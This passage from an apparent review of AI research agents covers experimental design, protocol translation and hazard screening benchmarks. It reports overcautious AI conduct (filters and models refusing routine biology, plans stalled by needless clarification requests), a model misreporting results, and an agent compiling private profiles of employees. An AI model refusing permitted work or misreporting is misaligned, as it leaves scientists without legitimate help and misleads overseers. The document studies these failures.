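|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arginine, caffeine | Rose | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| 2 | Glutamate, spermine | Unclear | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| 3 | Glutamate, formic acid | Unclear | Lower | Higher | No |
| 4 | Glutamine, acetic acid | No significant rise | Higher | Lower | No |
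| 5 | Lysine, concentrated sucrose | Rose | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| 6 | Arginine, lithium | Rose | Higher | Unclear | No |
| 7 | Proline, lactic acid | Rose | Higher | Unclear | No |
| 8 | Aminoadipate, formic acid | Fell | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| 9 | Proline, formic acid | Unclear | Lower | Unclear | No |

Hypothesis 8 came from a second regression, on the data from experiment 3, and the researchers tested it in a new experiment. They checked hypothesis 9 using only stored data.

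Resistance changed in the predicted direction in three cases (1, 2 and 8), changed in the opposite direction in three (3, 4 and 5), and showed no clear change in the other three. Random guessing would also get about three of the six clear results right. Six results are too few to judge the method, since its true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Only hypothesis 1 succeeded on every count: the arginine level rose, resistance fell as predicted, and the control had a smaller effect. The title of the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), suggests a clearer success than these results show.

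The wrong predictions still have some value. The system predicted that lysine would harm yeast exposed to concentrated sucrose, but lysine strongly protected the yeast. That result is worth following up as a new hypothesis with its own experiment, because the data that suggested a hypothesis can't also confirm it.

### Testing both halves of the hypothesis

Each yeast hypothesis has two parts. The supplement should raise the level of a substance in the cells, and the higher level should change resistance. The general form is that an intervention changes A, and A changes B. An experiment that measures only B can't show whether A contributed to the change.

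Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, but the glutamate level in the cells did not rise. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that the cells converted it into something else, which increased the sensitivity. With aminoadipate, its level in the cells fell while resistance rose. In both cases the prediction came true, but probably not for the proposed reason. In experiments 6 and 7, the level rose and resistance did not clearly change, which counts against the second half of the hypothesis, that a change in the level alters resistance. If neither had changed, the second half would still be untested, and it would be a mistake to record it as refuted.

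The orbic acid experiment should therefore measure signal S as well as the film's thickness. If the film gets thinner while the signal stays the same, the acid works in some way other than the path in the graph.

The experimental system must also include the mechanism that the hypothesis proposes. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that would kill breast cancer cells in a dish. GPT-4 proposed cimetidine with disulfiram, and its explanation was that cimetidine's "reduction of gastric acid" might enhance disulfiram's effect. A dish of breast cancer cells has no gastric acid, so no result from this experiment could support that explanation.

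Another common mistake is testing a hypothesis in the wrong direction. Hypotheses 1, 4 and 6 were about lower amino acid levels, but it is easier to add an amino acid to a culture than to remove one from a cell. The researchers therefore tested the inverse, which doesn't follow logically from the original hypotheses. If yeast already makes enough arginine, extra arginine may do nothing even though a shortage does harm.

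The LLMs in the yeast study also mistook the direction of effects and misread combined conditions when the researchers tried more complex hypotheses. Ordinary software can check the direction by multiplying signs, as it can for a path in the graph. In hypothesis 4, both signs are positive because less glutamine means less resistance and adding glutamine should raise its level, so the software should reject a plan that predicts less resistance from adding glutamine. When a hypothesis combines conditions, the plan should list each one separately ("lithium present", "arginine added") and name the group of samples that meets them all.

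### Controls

Experiment 1 shows why one treated group and one untreated group are not enough. Caffeine alone reduced growth by 53.4%. Arginine alone reduced it by 2.5% per millimolar, which compounds to about 12% at 5 millimolar. If the two acted independently, yeast given both would reach

0.466 × 0.88 = 0.41

or 41% of normal growth. But each millimolar of arginine reduced the growth of caffeine-treated yeast by a further 19%, which brings the figure down to about 14%. The gap between 41% and 14% is the interaction, and it is the evidence that arginine makes caffeine more toxic. Calculating it takes four groups: untreated, arginine only, caffeine only, and both.

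The negative control then shows whether the interaction is specific to arginine. At 5 millimolar, the extra reduction was about 65% with arginine and 31.6% with alanine, the control, so roughly half the effect might come from adding any amino acid. In experiment 3, alanine had a much bigger effect than glutamate, the supplement being tested. Alanine increased the growth of yeast treated with formic acid by 486% and almost cancelled the damage. Without this control, glutamate's smaller benefit would have seemed specific to glutamate.

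A negative control should have no effect, yet in all seven experiments on hypotheses 1 to 7 the control had a statistically significant one. A likely reason is that the control was chosen because a regression found no link between its natural level and the trait in mutants. That is weak evidence that adding a large dose to the medium will have no effect. A laboratory should first test a control at the planned dose, or use two or three different controls. It should also compare the supplement's effect directly with the control's, because finding that one is significant and the other isn't doesn't show that they differ.

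To choose controls for orbic acid, the designer can list the other explanations for a thinner film and look for comparisons on which they disagree:

| Comparison | If the acid reduces signal S | If acidity weakens the film | If orbic acid kills the bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbic acid | Thin film | Thin film | Thin film |
| A similar acid that doesn't affect enzyme E | Normal film | Thin film | Normal film |
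| Orbic acid with signal S added back | Normal film | Thin film | Thin film |
| Count of living bacteria with orbic acid | Unchanged | Unchanged | Reduced |

The obvious experiment, in the top row, gives the same result under all three explanations. Adding the signal back is the best single test of the hypothesis, because the film should return only under the proposed mechanism. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes an earlier robot scientist, Adam, that chose its experiments to tell competing hypotheses apart.

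A positive control, a treatment known to work, shows that the experiment could have detected an effect. For the catheter tubing, this could be a coating known to prevent film. If the coating fails too, something is wrong with the experiment, and a negative result for orbic acid is not evidence that the acid doesn't work.

Choosing positive controls takes knowledge of the test system. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues let GPT-4 choose the controls for its own experiment. They thought its choices were fair, but later wrote that it "may have been wiser" to choose the controls themselves. The study looked for synergy, meaning that two drugs together do more than the better one alone. One of the two positive controls, a pair of breast cancer drugs, had a synergy score of −2.59. The other scored only 1.02 and included cyclophosphamide, which the liver has to activate before it works. Three of GPT-4's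 12 pairs scored higher than both controls, but the controls scored so low that they were easy to beat.

In *BioMARS 2.0*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a biomedical knowledge graph to choose six drugs that might protect retinal tissue from a toxic chemical. Their positive control, a drug known to block the damage, worked in all three experiments. But they dissolved some of the drugs in the solvent DMSO and had no group that received only the solvent. Higher doses of those drugs also contained more solvent, so the experiment can't fully separate the drugs' effects from the solvent's. An LLM could easily omit the same control, because a published methods section may mention the solvent only once. Requiring a control group for every solvent in the plan would catch this omission.

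### Doses and replicates

The doses should run from one that probably does nothing to one that clearly does something. Above that range, almost any substance is harmful. In the breast cancer study, 12 of the 18 drugs harmed the cancer cells and 11 harmed the healthy ones. Without the highest dose, 6 harmed the cancer cells and 8 harmed the healthy ones. An agent that reports only whether a drug "worked" would miss this.

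The graph gives a starting dose of 200 micromolar for orbic acid, taken from Paper 1. Living cells may let in only part of the acid, so the plan might use 20, 60, 200 and 600 micromolar. The bacteria should grow normally at these doses in a pilot test. Otherwise, the film may be thin simply because there are fewer bacteria.

The number of replicates depends on how much the measurements vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

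*n* = 16 (*σ*/*δ*)²

samples, where *σ* is the standard deviation within a group. If film weights vary by 25% of the average and the laboratory wants to detect a 20% reduction, it needs 25 pieces of tubing per group. For a 50% reduction, four are enough. An interaction takes twice as many per group, because its estimate combines the random variation of four groups instead of two.

Brunnsåker and colleagues had about ten replicates per condition. With ten per group, a simple four-group design would reliably detect only interactions of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. Using several doses may have made smaller interactions detectable, but the experiments could still have missed modest effects for hypotheses 6 and 7, where the results were unclear.

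Replicates also have to be independent. Ten wells on one plate share the same medium, incubator and day, so a mistake in preparing the medium would affect all ten. Qiu and colleagues repeated the tests of their three most promising drugs in two further experiments. The repeats were important because the initial screen tested six drugs at three doses, making 18 comparisons. If none of the drugs worked and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. In the follow-up, the three drugs improved the measurement at some doses, but the statistical tests did not correct for the number of comparisons.

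Sample position matters too, because wells at the edge of a plate can dry out faster. The Chalmers system used layout software to arrange the plates and randomised the order in which samples entered the mass spectrometer.

### Deciding in advance what would refute the hypothesis

An LLM can explain almost any result after the fact. If the film gets thicker, the agent may write that a weak dose of acid stimulates the bacteria. The plan should therefore state beforehand which results would count against the hypothesis. For orbic acid at 200 micromolar, it could use these rules:

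- **Supported:** the film weighs at least 20% less than the untreated film, signal S falls, and adding the signal back restores the film.
- **Refuted:** signal S falls, but the film weighs at most 5% less, with a margin of error narrow enough to rule out a 20% reduction.
- **Inconclusive:** any other result, or a failed control.

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes agents that ran physics experiments. One set of data met all ten accuracy criteria that the agents had fixed in advance, but separate experimental controls failed, and the agent in charge kept the verdict "inconclusive". That agent had also rejected an earlier design because ordinary interpolation could predict the same values, so a success would not have supported the theory.

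*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that publishing an agent's code and results doesn't show whether the experiment's design could have falsified the hypothesis. Someone else can rerun the analysis and get the same numbers even if the experiment could not have come out differently.

An agent can also run a series of tests and stop when the evidence is strong enough. With ordinary p-values, stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. POPPER, a system that *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) discusses, avoids this by converting p-values into e-values. If there is no real effect, each e-value averages at most 1, whatever the earlier results were. The agent multiplies the e-values together after each test. If there is no real effect, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the agent can stop there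 and keep the false positive rate at or below 5%. For example, three tests with e-values of 4, 0.5 and 12 give a product of 24, so the agent can stop after the third test even though the second result was weak.

### How well newer models design experiments

The Chalmers group used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so the mistakes in that study are weak evidence about current models. Later tests show that current models still have difficulty designing experiments.

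*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) tests models on 52 problems from the records of real laboratories. The model reads the notes the laboratory had at the time, requests experiments within a budget, and writes a report. A separate agent supplies the readings from the laboratory's records or from programs fitted to them. A report that misses any core point scores zero. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score of any model, 45.0 out of 100, while an expert's route taken from the records scored 97.8.

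Bad experimental decisions caused 12 of Claude Opus 5.5's 16 zero scores on tasks that needed experiments. Most often, the model accepted an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from others. In one task, a sugar measurement in oysters came out about 30% too low. The model checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but never tested the transfer of one microlitre of sample, which delivered only about 70% of the intended volume. More experiments would rarely have helped. Only 8 of the model's 21 failed runs had used at least 90% of their budget, and doubling the budget for those 8 turned only 2 into passes.

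Wan and Zhu also had the model write a plan before each run. The model earned 87% of the available credit for decisions that the plan stated in full and 62% for those the plan did not mention. Reviewing the plan is therefore useful but not enough, because when the model lost credit on a fully stated decision, it had usually carried out the decision correctly and then misread or misreported the result.

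Adapting an existing protocol is more routine, but models do only somewhat better at it. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collects 149 cases in which a scientist changed a published protocol for a new purpose. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the credit, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even the best of ten attempts by Claude Opus 5 missed about a quarter of the credit. The models had more trouble with practical judgement, such as deciding which of several possible causes was most likely, than with drawing conclusions from data. The researchers chose difficult cases and did not test human experts, so the scores don't show how the models compare with a technician doing routine work.

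Agents are particularly weak at designing controls. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, reports a case in which no agent recovered the human researchers' control-based design in any run.

Models write better protocols when they have better source material. The protocol writer in BioMARS 2.0 extracts operations, recipes and timings from a source article and links each to its passage before writing the protocol. Across four models, its protocols scored 14.5% to 20.9% higher than those from a standard retrieval tool. In one example, it kept the instruction to use 5% oxygen until day 10 and 20% afterwards, which the standard tool had dropped. This method improves the details of a known procedure, but it doesn't add a control missing from the source article.

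At present, an agent is best used to draft the plan and list possible confounders. A specialist should then ask what else could produce the predicted result and add a comparison to test each plausible alternative.

### From a written plan to robot commands

"Add orbic acid to the wells and incubate for two days" is clear enough for an experienced technician. A robot needs the volume, the position of each well, the pipette, the temperature and the order of movements. The safest approach is to have the LLM fill in a fixed form, called a schema, and let ordinary software do the rest:

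| Field | Value | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Orbic acid, 10 millimolar stock | Is it in the list of stocks? |
| Final concentration | 200 micromolar | Is the unit allowed? |
| Final volume in the well | 200 microlitres | Does the well hold that much? |
| Volume of stock to add | 4 microlitres | Does it match the other values, and can the pipette measure it? |
| Duration | 48 hours | Is it a number with a unit of time? |
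| Temperature | Missing | Stop and ask |

The software calculates the fourth value from the first three:

200 micromolar ÷ 10,000 micromolar × 200 microlitres = 4 microlitres

If the LLM writes "200 millimolar" by mistake, the calculated volume is 4,000 microlitres, far more than the well can hold, so the software rejects it. But if the LLM writes "2 millimolar", the volume is 40 microlitres, which fits, and the experiment would run at ten times the intended dose. To catch this error, the software also needs to compare the dose with the range in the approved plan.

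If a source omits a value, the system should leave it blank until someone supplies it. In one example from BioMARS 2.0, the source specified changing the medium every other day but gave no volume, and the system left that field empty. If an LLM fills the gap with a typical value, the protocol looks complete and readers can't tell that nobody chose that value.

OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks through a schema of this kind. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the schema's checks ensured that the experiments were "properly specified". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* says they also checked whether the designs were scientifically sound. A schema can require a control group, but it can't determine whether alanine is a suitable control for arginine.

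### Rule-based translation and a second model as checker

In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the whole translation, from text to robot commands, on 30 instructions for ELISA, a method that uses antibodies to measure a substance in small wells. An LLM, the parser, turns the instructions into a structured list and separates manual steps from those for the robot. A rule-based program then converts each robot step into commands. "Wash four times", for example, becomes 34 commands. A second LLM, the validator, compares the commands with the original text and sends any errors back to the parser, which gets up to three attempts.

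The rule-based program was faster and more accurate than GPT-5 writing the commands directly. GPT-5's commands broke rules about pipette tips and coordinates, or came in the wrong order. The program always gives the same commands for the same list, so nearly all the remaining errors came from the parser. However, somebody has to write new rules for each new type of experiment or robot.

The validator's usefulness depended on which model did the checking. Choi and colleagues combined seven parsers with three validators. With GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick as the validator, accuracy hardly changed, because both approved too much. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose for all seven parsers:

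| Parser | Accuracy before checking | After up to three attempts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.998 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.931 | About 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick | About 0.4 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 0.35–0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.069 | About 0.13 |

Choosing a validator from a different developer is therefore not enough. GPT-5 was the best parser but a poor validator, even when it checked Llama's output. A laboratory should put deliberate errors into some protocols and count how many the validator finds.

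Even the good validator approved bad translations. It eventually passed about 40% of the protocols from GPT-4.1-nano, whose average accuracy was only 0.13. Even if every rejected protocol scored zero, the approved ones averaged at most about 0.33 (0.13/0.4). Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad translation passes. If a validator wrongly approves one bad translation in five, and the parser never gets the protocol right, the chance that a bad version passes within three independent attempts is 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. A protocol that needed several attempts therefore deserves closer human review than one that passed immediately.

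An experiment can also be flawed even when its instructions are translated perfectly into commands. In a demonstration, the system measured protein in five serum samples by comparing them with standards of 5 to 25 micrograms per millilitre. The validator, which checked only whether the commands matched the instructions, approved them at the first attempt, and the robot ran them without trouble. The samples measured 2.2 to 4.5 micrograms per millilitre, below the lowest standard, where the calibration is less reliable.

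Rules about the particular type of experiment can catch some of these problems. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 such rules for a common pipetting robot. One concerns PCR, a method that detects DNA by copying it. The negative control contains no DNA, so the robot must never touch it with a tip that has been in a DNA sample. A script that reuses the tip runs without an error message and ruins the control.

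Setty and colleagues inserted errors into 13 scripts and mixed them with 11 that they believed to be correct. Five LLMs found all 13 errors, with or without the list of rules. The rules mainly prevented false alarms, which fell from 3–8 per model to 1–3. A simple pattern-matching program with the rules but no LLM missed five errors. Two of the supposedly correct scripts, both from the manufacturer's tutorials, also reused tips. Each inserted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the test doesn't show how well the method finds mistakes the rules don't cover.

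A protocol's unstated conditions are harder to translate than its actions. In tests for *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026), LLMs reached an F1 score of about 0.70 when listing the actions in a protocol. The best scores were 0.44 for conditions required before each step, such as a tube being open, and 0.46 for conditions expected afterwards. Experienced technicians know these conditions without reading them, but for a robot, a specialist has to write them down once for each type of action. The software can then attach them to every protocol that uses that action.

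## Screening the plan for accidents and misuse

A technician can follow a correct protocol exactly and still breathe in chlorine. The hazard screen, an automatic check of the whole plan, has to cover both unintended harm (accidents) and intended harm (misuse). Chaturvedi and colleagues call protection against accidents "safety" and protection against misuse "security".

A user who is about to cause an accident usually wants to be warned, so the screen can rely on that user's answers to questions and suggest a safer procedure. Someone planning misuse may lie about the purpose, so the screen has to check what the plan would produce. A plan for misuse may also be safe for the person who runs it, and a screen for accidents will then pass it.

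Accidents take several forms, which the catheter experiment can illustrate:

| Hazard | Example | What the screen needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible chemicals | Someone disinfects acid-treated tubing with bleach | Every substance, including those for cleaning and waste |
| Heat | Tubing rinsed with alcohol goes into a hot drying oven | Temperatures and flammability |
| Scale | A reaction that stays cool in a test tube overheats in a tank | Total quantities and cooling capacity |
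| Toxic product | PVC tubing overheats and gives off hydrogen chloride | What each material can turn into |
| Wrong containment | A strain from a patient replaces a harmless laboratory strain | The exact strain and the room's biosafety level |

Scale is easy to overlook because the chemistry doesn't change. A vessel ten times as large in every dimension holds 1,000 times as much, so the reaction gives off 1,000 times as much heat. The wall has only 100 times the area, so each square centimetre has to carry away ten times as much heat.

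The last row concerns biosafety levels, which run from 1, for organisms that rarely harm healthy adults, to 4, for the most dangerous. A knowledge graph can cause this mistake if its ontology has only one node per species. The harmless strain in Paper 2 and a strain from an infected patient would then share a node, so the agent could swap them without any sign that the plan had changed.

### Why a missing hazard link is weak evidence of safety

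The catheter graph happens to contain the link between orbic acid, bleach and chlorine, but many research graphs would lack such a link. Scientists publish experiments for their results, rarely write up near misses, and leave out precautions that any chemist would take. Extraction software also misses some of the hazards that papers mention, and a relation list designed for finding treatments may not include "reacts dangerously with".

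Suppose that 10% of the pairs of substances in a laboratory are dangerous to mix, and that the graph records 30% of those dangers. Among pairs with no hazard link, the share that is dangerous is

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) = 7.2%

In this invented example, finding no hazard link between two substances lowers the risk that the pair is dangerous only from 10% to 7.2%. A plan with five substances has ten pairs. If the pairs are independent and none has a hazard link, there is still a 53% chance that at least one is dangerous. With a source that records 95% of the dangers, that chance falls to about 5%. The value of a search that finds no hazard links therefore depends on how complete the source is.

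The screen should take its hazard data from sources designed to record hazards, such as suppliers' safety data sheets, tables of incompatible chemicals and official control lists. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extracted 1,548 controlled substances from such lists, including those of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the European Union's chemicals regulation. The graph should also distinguish "checked, no hazard found" from "not checked", because a missing entry can mean either and only the first is a reason to go ahead.

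### SciToolAgent's safeguard database

*SciToolAgent* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of this type for an agent that chooses its programs from a graph of software tools. The safeguard database contains hazardous compounds from PubChem, a public chemical database, and toxic proteins from UniProtKB, a public protein database.

When a tool handles a molecule, the software turns the molecule into a fingerprint, a list of its structural features, and compares it with every entry in the database. If the molecule has *a* features, the entry has *b*, and they share *c*, the standard measures of similarity are

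- Tanimoto: *c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)
- Dice: 2*c* / (*a* + *b*)
- Cosine: *c* / √(*ab*)

The software averages the three scores for each entry and issues a warning if the highest average exceeds 0.95. For example, two molecules with 40 features each, 39 of them shared, score 0.951, 0.975 and 0.975. The average is 0.967, so the software would flag the match. For proteins, it aligns the two sequences and uses the percentage that matches.

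In a demonstration, a user asked what phenol and chlorine produce. One tool predicted 4-chlorophenol, and the safety check warned that this product is toxic and needs careful handling. Two other agents, ReAct and Reflexion, predicted the product without a warning because they had no safety check. The reported warning covered only the product, although chlorine itself is a toxic gas.

The check is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it covers only part of the problem. It looks for resemblance to known entries, so it will miss a dangerous substance that is new or absent from the database. It applies only to tools that the graph marks as high-risk, so it would not run on a high-risk tool that the graph mislabels. It also judges substances one at a time, so orbic acid and bleach might both pass. The chlorine would come up only if the agent asked a tool what the two produce together,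 which it is unlikely to do for a cleaning step. Ding and colleagues do not report how often the check misses hazards or raises false alarms.

### How well models recognise laboratory hazards

An LLM can consider temperatures, quantities and cleaning steps that a database of substances leaves out, and several benchmarks test how well it does this. LabSafety Bench's 3,128 items use text and pictures of laboratories but don't put the model in charge of a robot. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives models the view from cameras on a laboratory robot's head, torso and wrists. Its 164 tasks, recorded at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, range from harmless ones to some that the robot should refuse outright.

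The models answered multiple-choice questions and then, in a more open format, identified the hazards and wrote a plan:

| | Multiple choice (%) | Safety score, open format (%) | Accuracy at the two highest danger levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 77.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 72.1 |

Models did much worse when they had to find the hazards themselves than when the hazards were listed among the answers, and a research agent has to find them itself. At the two highest danger levels, the right response is to stop and alert someone or to refuse. Gemini 3 Pro got almost a quarter of these tasks wrong, compared with one in 18 for people. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Some of the difficulty also comes from recognising clear glassware and warning symbols in camera images,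 which doesn't affect a screen that reads a written plan.

### Comparing the plan with the laboratory's own records

Whether a written plan is safe can depend on a fact about one laboratory on one day, such as the pressure its vessel can withstand. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on this kind of problem in *ChemTriage*. They wrote three versions of the laboratory records for each of 34 published chemical syntheses. The right response was to approve the plan if the records supported it, ask a person if a necessary fact was missing, and reject the plan if a record contradicted it. In one set, the versions differed only in the recorded concentration of a reagent, which was correct, missing, or less than half the required value.

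GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone, approved only 5 of 32 plans that the records fully supported. It asked for clarification on 81% of the supported plans and 85% of those with a missing fact, so users could learn almost nothing from its requests about whether a fact was missing. A committee of specialist agents asked too rarely. Of 27 plans with a missing fact, it approved 12, rejected 11 and asked for clarification on only 4.

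Some of the committee's errors came from ordinary software. In one case, the agent that weighed the specialists' reports recommended rejection, but the program returned an approval. The program discarded any objection that did not cite a valid record and approved the plan if no objections remained. The researchers reran the program with the same reports, changing only the recommendation, and it approved the plan every time. A screen should instead stop whenever an objection is unresolved or a component fails.

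The ChemTriage system handles each plan in this order:

1. A cheaper model lists every requirement of the plan and the record that supports it, and marks each requirement as established, unresolved or contradicted.
2. If an explicit requirement for success fails, the review ends there. No later step can turn the result into an approval.
3. Otherwise, GPT-5.6 Sol reviews the same documents without seeing the first model's answer.
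4. If only the cheaper model has raised an objection based on a constraint or an implied requirement, Sol decides whether it really blocks the run.

This system approved 12 of the 32 supported plans, and it never rejected a plan that was supported or merely lacked a fact. It wrongly approved 5 of 55 plans it should have stopped, compared with 17 for the committee. It made slightly more wrong approvals than Sol alone, 6 against 4 out of 64. It cost about 16 cents per plan.

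Even the best of the three systems therefore delayed most of the good plans. The models judged 94% to 98% of individual quantities correctly but had more trouble deciding which facts mattered before the run. In one case, the reviewer required a measurement of the product, which nobody could make until the synthesis was finished. The test may also be easier than real work, because a simple word-counting program guessed the right response from the altered record alone in 92 of 102 cases.

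### Harmless steps that add up to a dangerous plan

A screen that checks each step separately will approve both the orbic acid and the bleach. Misuse raises the same problem when a series of ordinary searches and calculations leads to something the screen would have refused as a single request.

*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. An agent was planning a trial of an immunosuppressant in transplant patients. It searched the literature, modelled doses of up to 500 milligrams, and wrote a protocol that raised the dose quickly, left no drug-free intervals and checked patients once a month. Each request passed screening on its own, but together they would have exposed patients with weak immune systems to high doses under little supervision. The system changed the plan to weekly checks, drug-free intervals and a limit of 200 milligrams until an ethics board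 had reviewed it.

SciTrace builds on an earlier system and its set of test tasks, SciSafetyBench, both of which *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced. SciSafetyBench has 240 research tasks in six fields, divided equally among tasks with an openly malicious purpose, tasks with a hidden malicious purpose, tasks that could cause harm by mistake, and tasks that involve inherently dangerous work. Another 120 tasks test 30 simulated laboratory tools, each with rules about which settings are hazardous. LLMs drafted the tasks and experts reviewed them.

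SafeScientist adds four checks to an AI research system. The first screens the user's request, the second monitors the discussion between agents, the third examines the use of tools, and the fourth reviews the finished paper for ethical problems. In a comparison on 20 biology tasks, GPT-4o rated the papers' safety out of 5. The average was 2.45 for a system called AI Scientist and 3.30 for SafeScientist without its request screen.

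With the request screen, the average safety score rose to 4.83, but the system rejected 18 of the 20 tasks, and each rejection counted as a perfect 5. The other two tasks must have averaged about 3.3, the same as without the screen, so the entire increase came from rejected tasks.

In a separate test, the request screen rejected 86.67% of the research tasks in their original form. If the test used all 240 tasks, the screen rejected 208. Only 120 of the tasks have a malicious purpose, so at least 88 of the rejected tasks would have come from users who meant no harm. Refusing a task prevents an accident, but it doesn't give a scientist who has to work with infectious samples the safer procedure they need.

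The tool check raised the share of safe tool calls only from 43.3% to 50.0% when users meant well, but from 5.8% to 47.5% when instructions were malicious.

SciTrace makes two changes. A shared record carries every warning forward, so a concern about the original idea still counts when the agent designs the experiment. A verifier also examines each tool call together with all the earlier ones, and gives it a risk score:

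*s* = 0.4 *H* + 0.4 *C* + *r*

*H* is 1 if the research request is harmful and 0 if not. *C* is 1 if the calls form a dangerous sequence. The last term, *r*, is 0 for a call that is safe in itself, 0.1 for an uncertain one and 0.2 for an unsafe one. The verifier blocks calls that score above 0.5, suggests a safer version of those that score from 0.4 to 0.5, and allows the rest.

Under this formula, a call that is unsafe only in itself scores 0.2, and the verifier allows it. The verifier could therefore let a well-meaning user set a reactor to a dangerous temperature, although the warnings elsewhere in SciTrace might still stop the plan. A laboratory mainly worried about accidents would need to give the third term more weight or add fixed limits for each machine.

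Swaminathan and colleagues tested the system with four base models. These are the shares of tool calls that were safe:

| Base model | No safety system (%) | SafeScientist (%) | SciTrace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.5 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40.2 | 78.1 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0 | 79.5 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 81.2 | 94.7 |

With Qwen2.5-72B, the researchers also found 80 tasks in which SafeScientist had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. The new verifier caught 63 of them. It was weakest in information science, where it caught 9 of 14. It missed one agent that looked up a list of employees, then their publications, then their salary bands, building a private profile of each person. The extra checks made each run 37% to 44% slower.

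Checking the whole sequence is a sound idea, but the scores warrant caution. All four base models are old, with GPT-4o dating from 2024. GPT-4o was also the judge, and in an informal check on 60 tasks, its scores correlated less with human ratings in physics and materials science (about 0.62) than in biology and chemistry (about 0.81).

The two studies also report different results for SafeScientist. Its makers found that 50.0% of its tool calls were safe when it ran on GPT-4o with well-meaning users, while the later study reports 81.2%. The figures without a safety system are close, at 43.3% and 45.5%, so a difference in the tasks doesn't easily explain the gap. In another comparison, the SciTrace study's results for two rival systems running on Llama-3.1-70B are identical to the earlier results for those systems on the 20 biology tasks. It would be worth repeating the comparison independently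 before relying on it.

The SafeScientist tasks are all high-risk, often obviously so. Li and colleagues put 76% of them at the highest of five hazard levels and describe such scenarios as practically infeasible. Their own benchmark competes with SafeScientist's, but the criticism is reasonable, because a screen that recognises a request for a catastrophe may still overlook a common hazard such as bleach.

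### False alarms on ordinary research

Neither study reports how often its system interferes with ordinary, low-risk research. Swaminathan and colleagues did check that SciTrace wasn't simply refusing everything. Direct refusals rose by only 5.9 percentage points over SafeScientist, and more tasks ended in a safe alternative, but these were still high-risk tasks. In one of them, an agent was studying antibiotic resistance in a pathogen to find new treatments. The verifier redirected part of the work to a harmless laboratory strain, and a hospital with infected patients might well consider that a false alarm.

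*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms directly by giving agents 61 routine tasks based on published biology and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task was a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles antivenom research. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones.

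Most of the refusals came from filters that the model's provider runs before the agent starts work. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks in one setup, and the model itself declined another 4%. The filters seem to react to words such as "pathogen", which are common in legitimate biology. When the researchers asked agents to judge the tasks instead of doing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% when they carried out the tasks. This evidence is weak because the filters blocked so many runs that few judgements remained.

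SciHazard contains 600 legitimate questions about defence, detection and emergency response that use the same alarming words as its 2,400 hazardous ones. Models differed greatly in how they treated the two groups:

| Model | Refused hazardous questions (%) | Refused legitimate questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.6 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.0 | 22.8 |
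| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8 | 26.0 |

A model can limit harm without refusing. GPT-5.4 seldom refused, but its answers to hazardous questions were the least harmful of any standard model in the test. A model may also refuse less often when it becomes part of an agent. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of the hazardous questions on its own, but only 45.0% as a research agent that searches the web. A laboratory therefore can't judge an agent from the safety scores of its base model.

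False alarms do more damage in a long plan because one refusal can stop the whole task. If each step independently has a 2% chance of an unnecessary refusal, a 20-step plan has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of failing for that reason.

### What happens when dangerous plans are rare

Suppose a laboratory's agents write 1,000 plans, of which 20 are dangerous. A screen catches 90% of the dangerous plans and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones:

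| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe | 98 | 882 | 980 |
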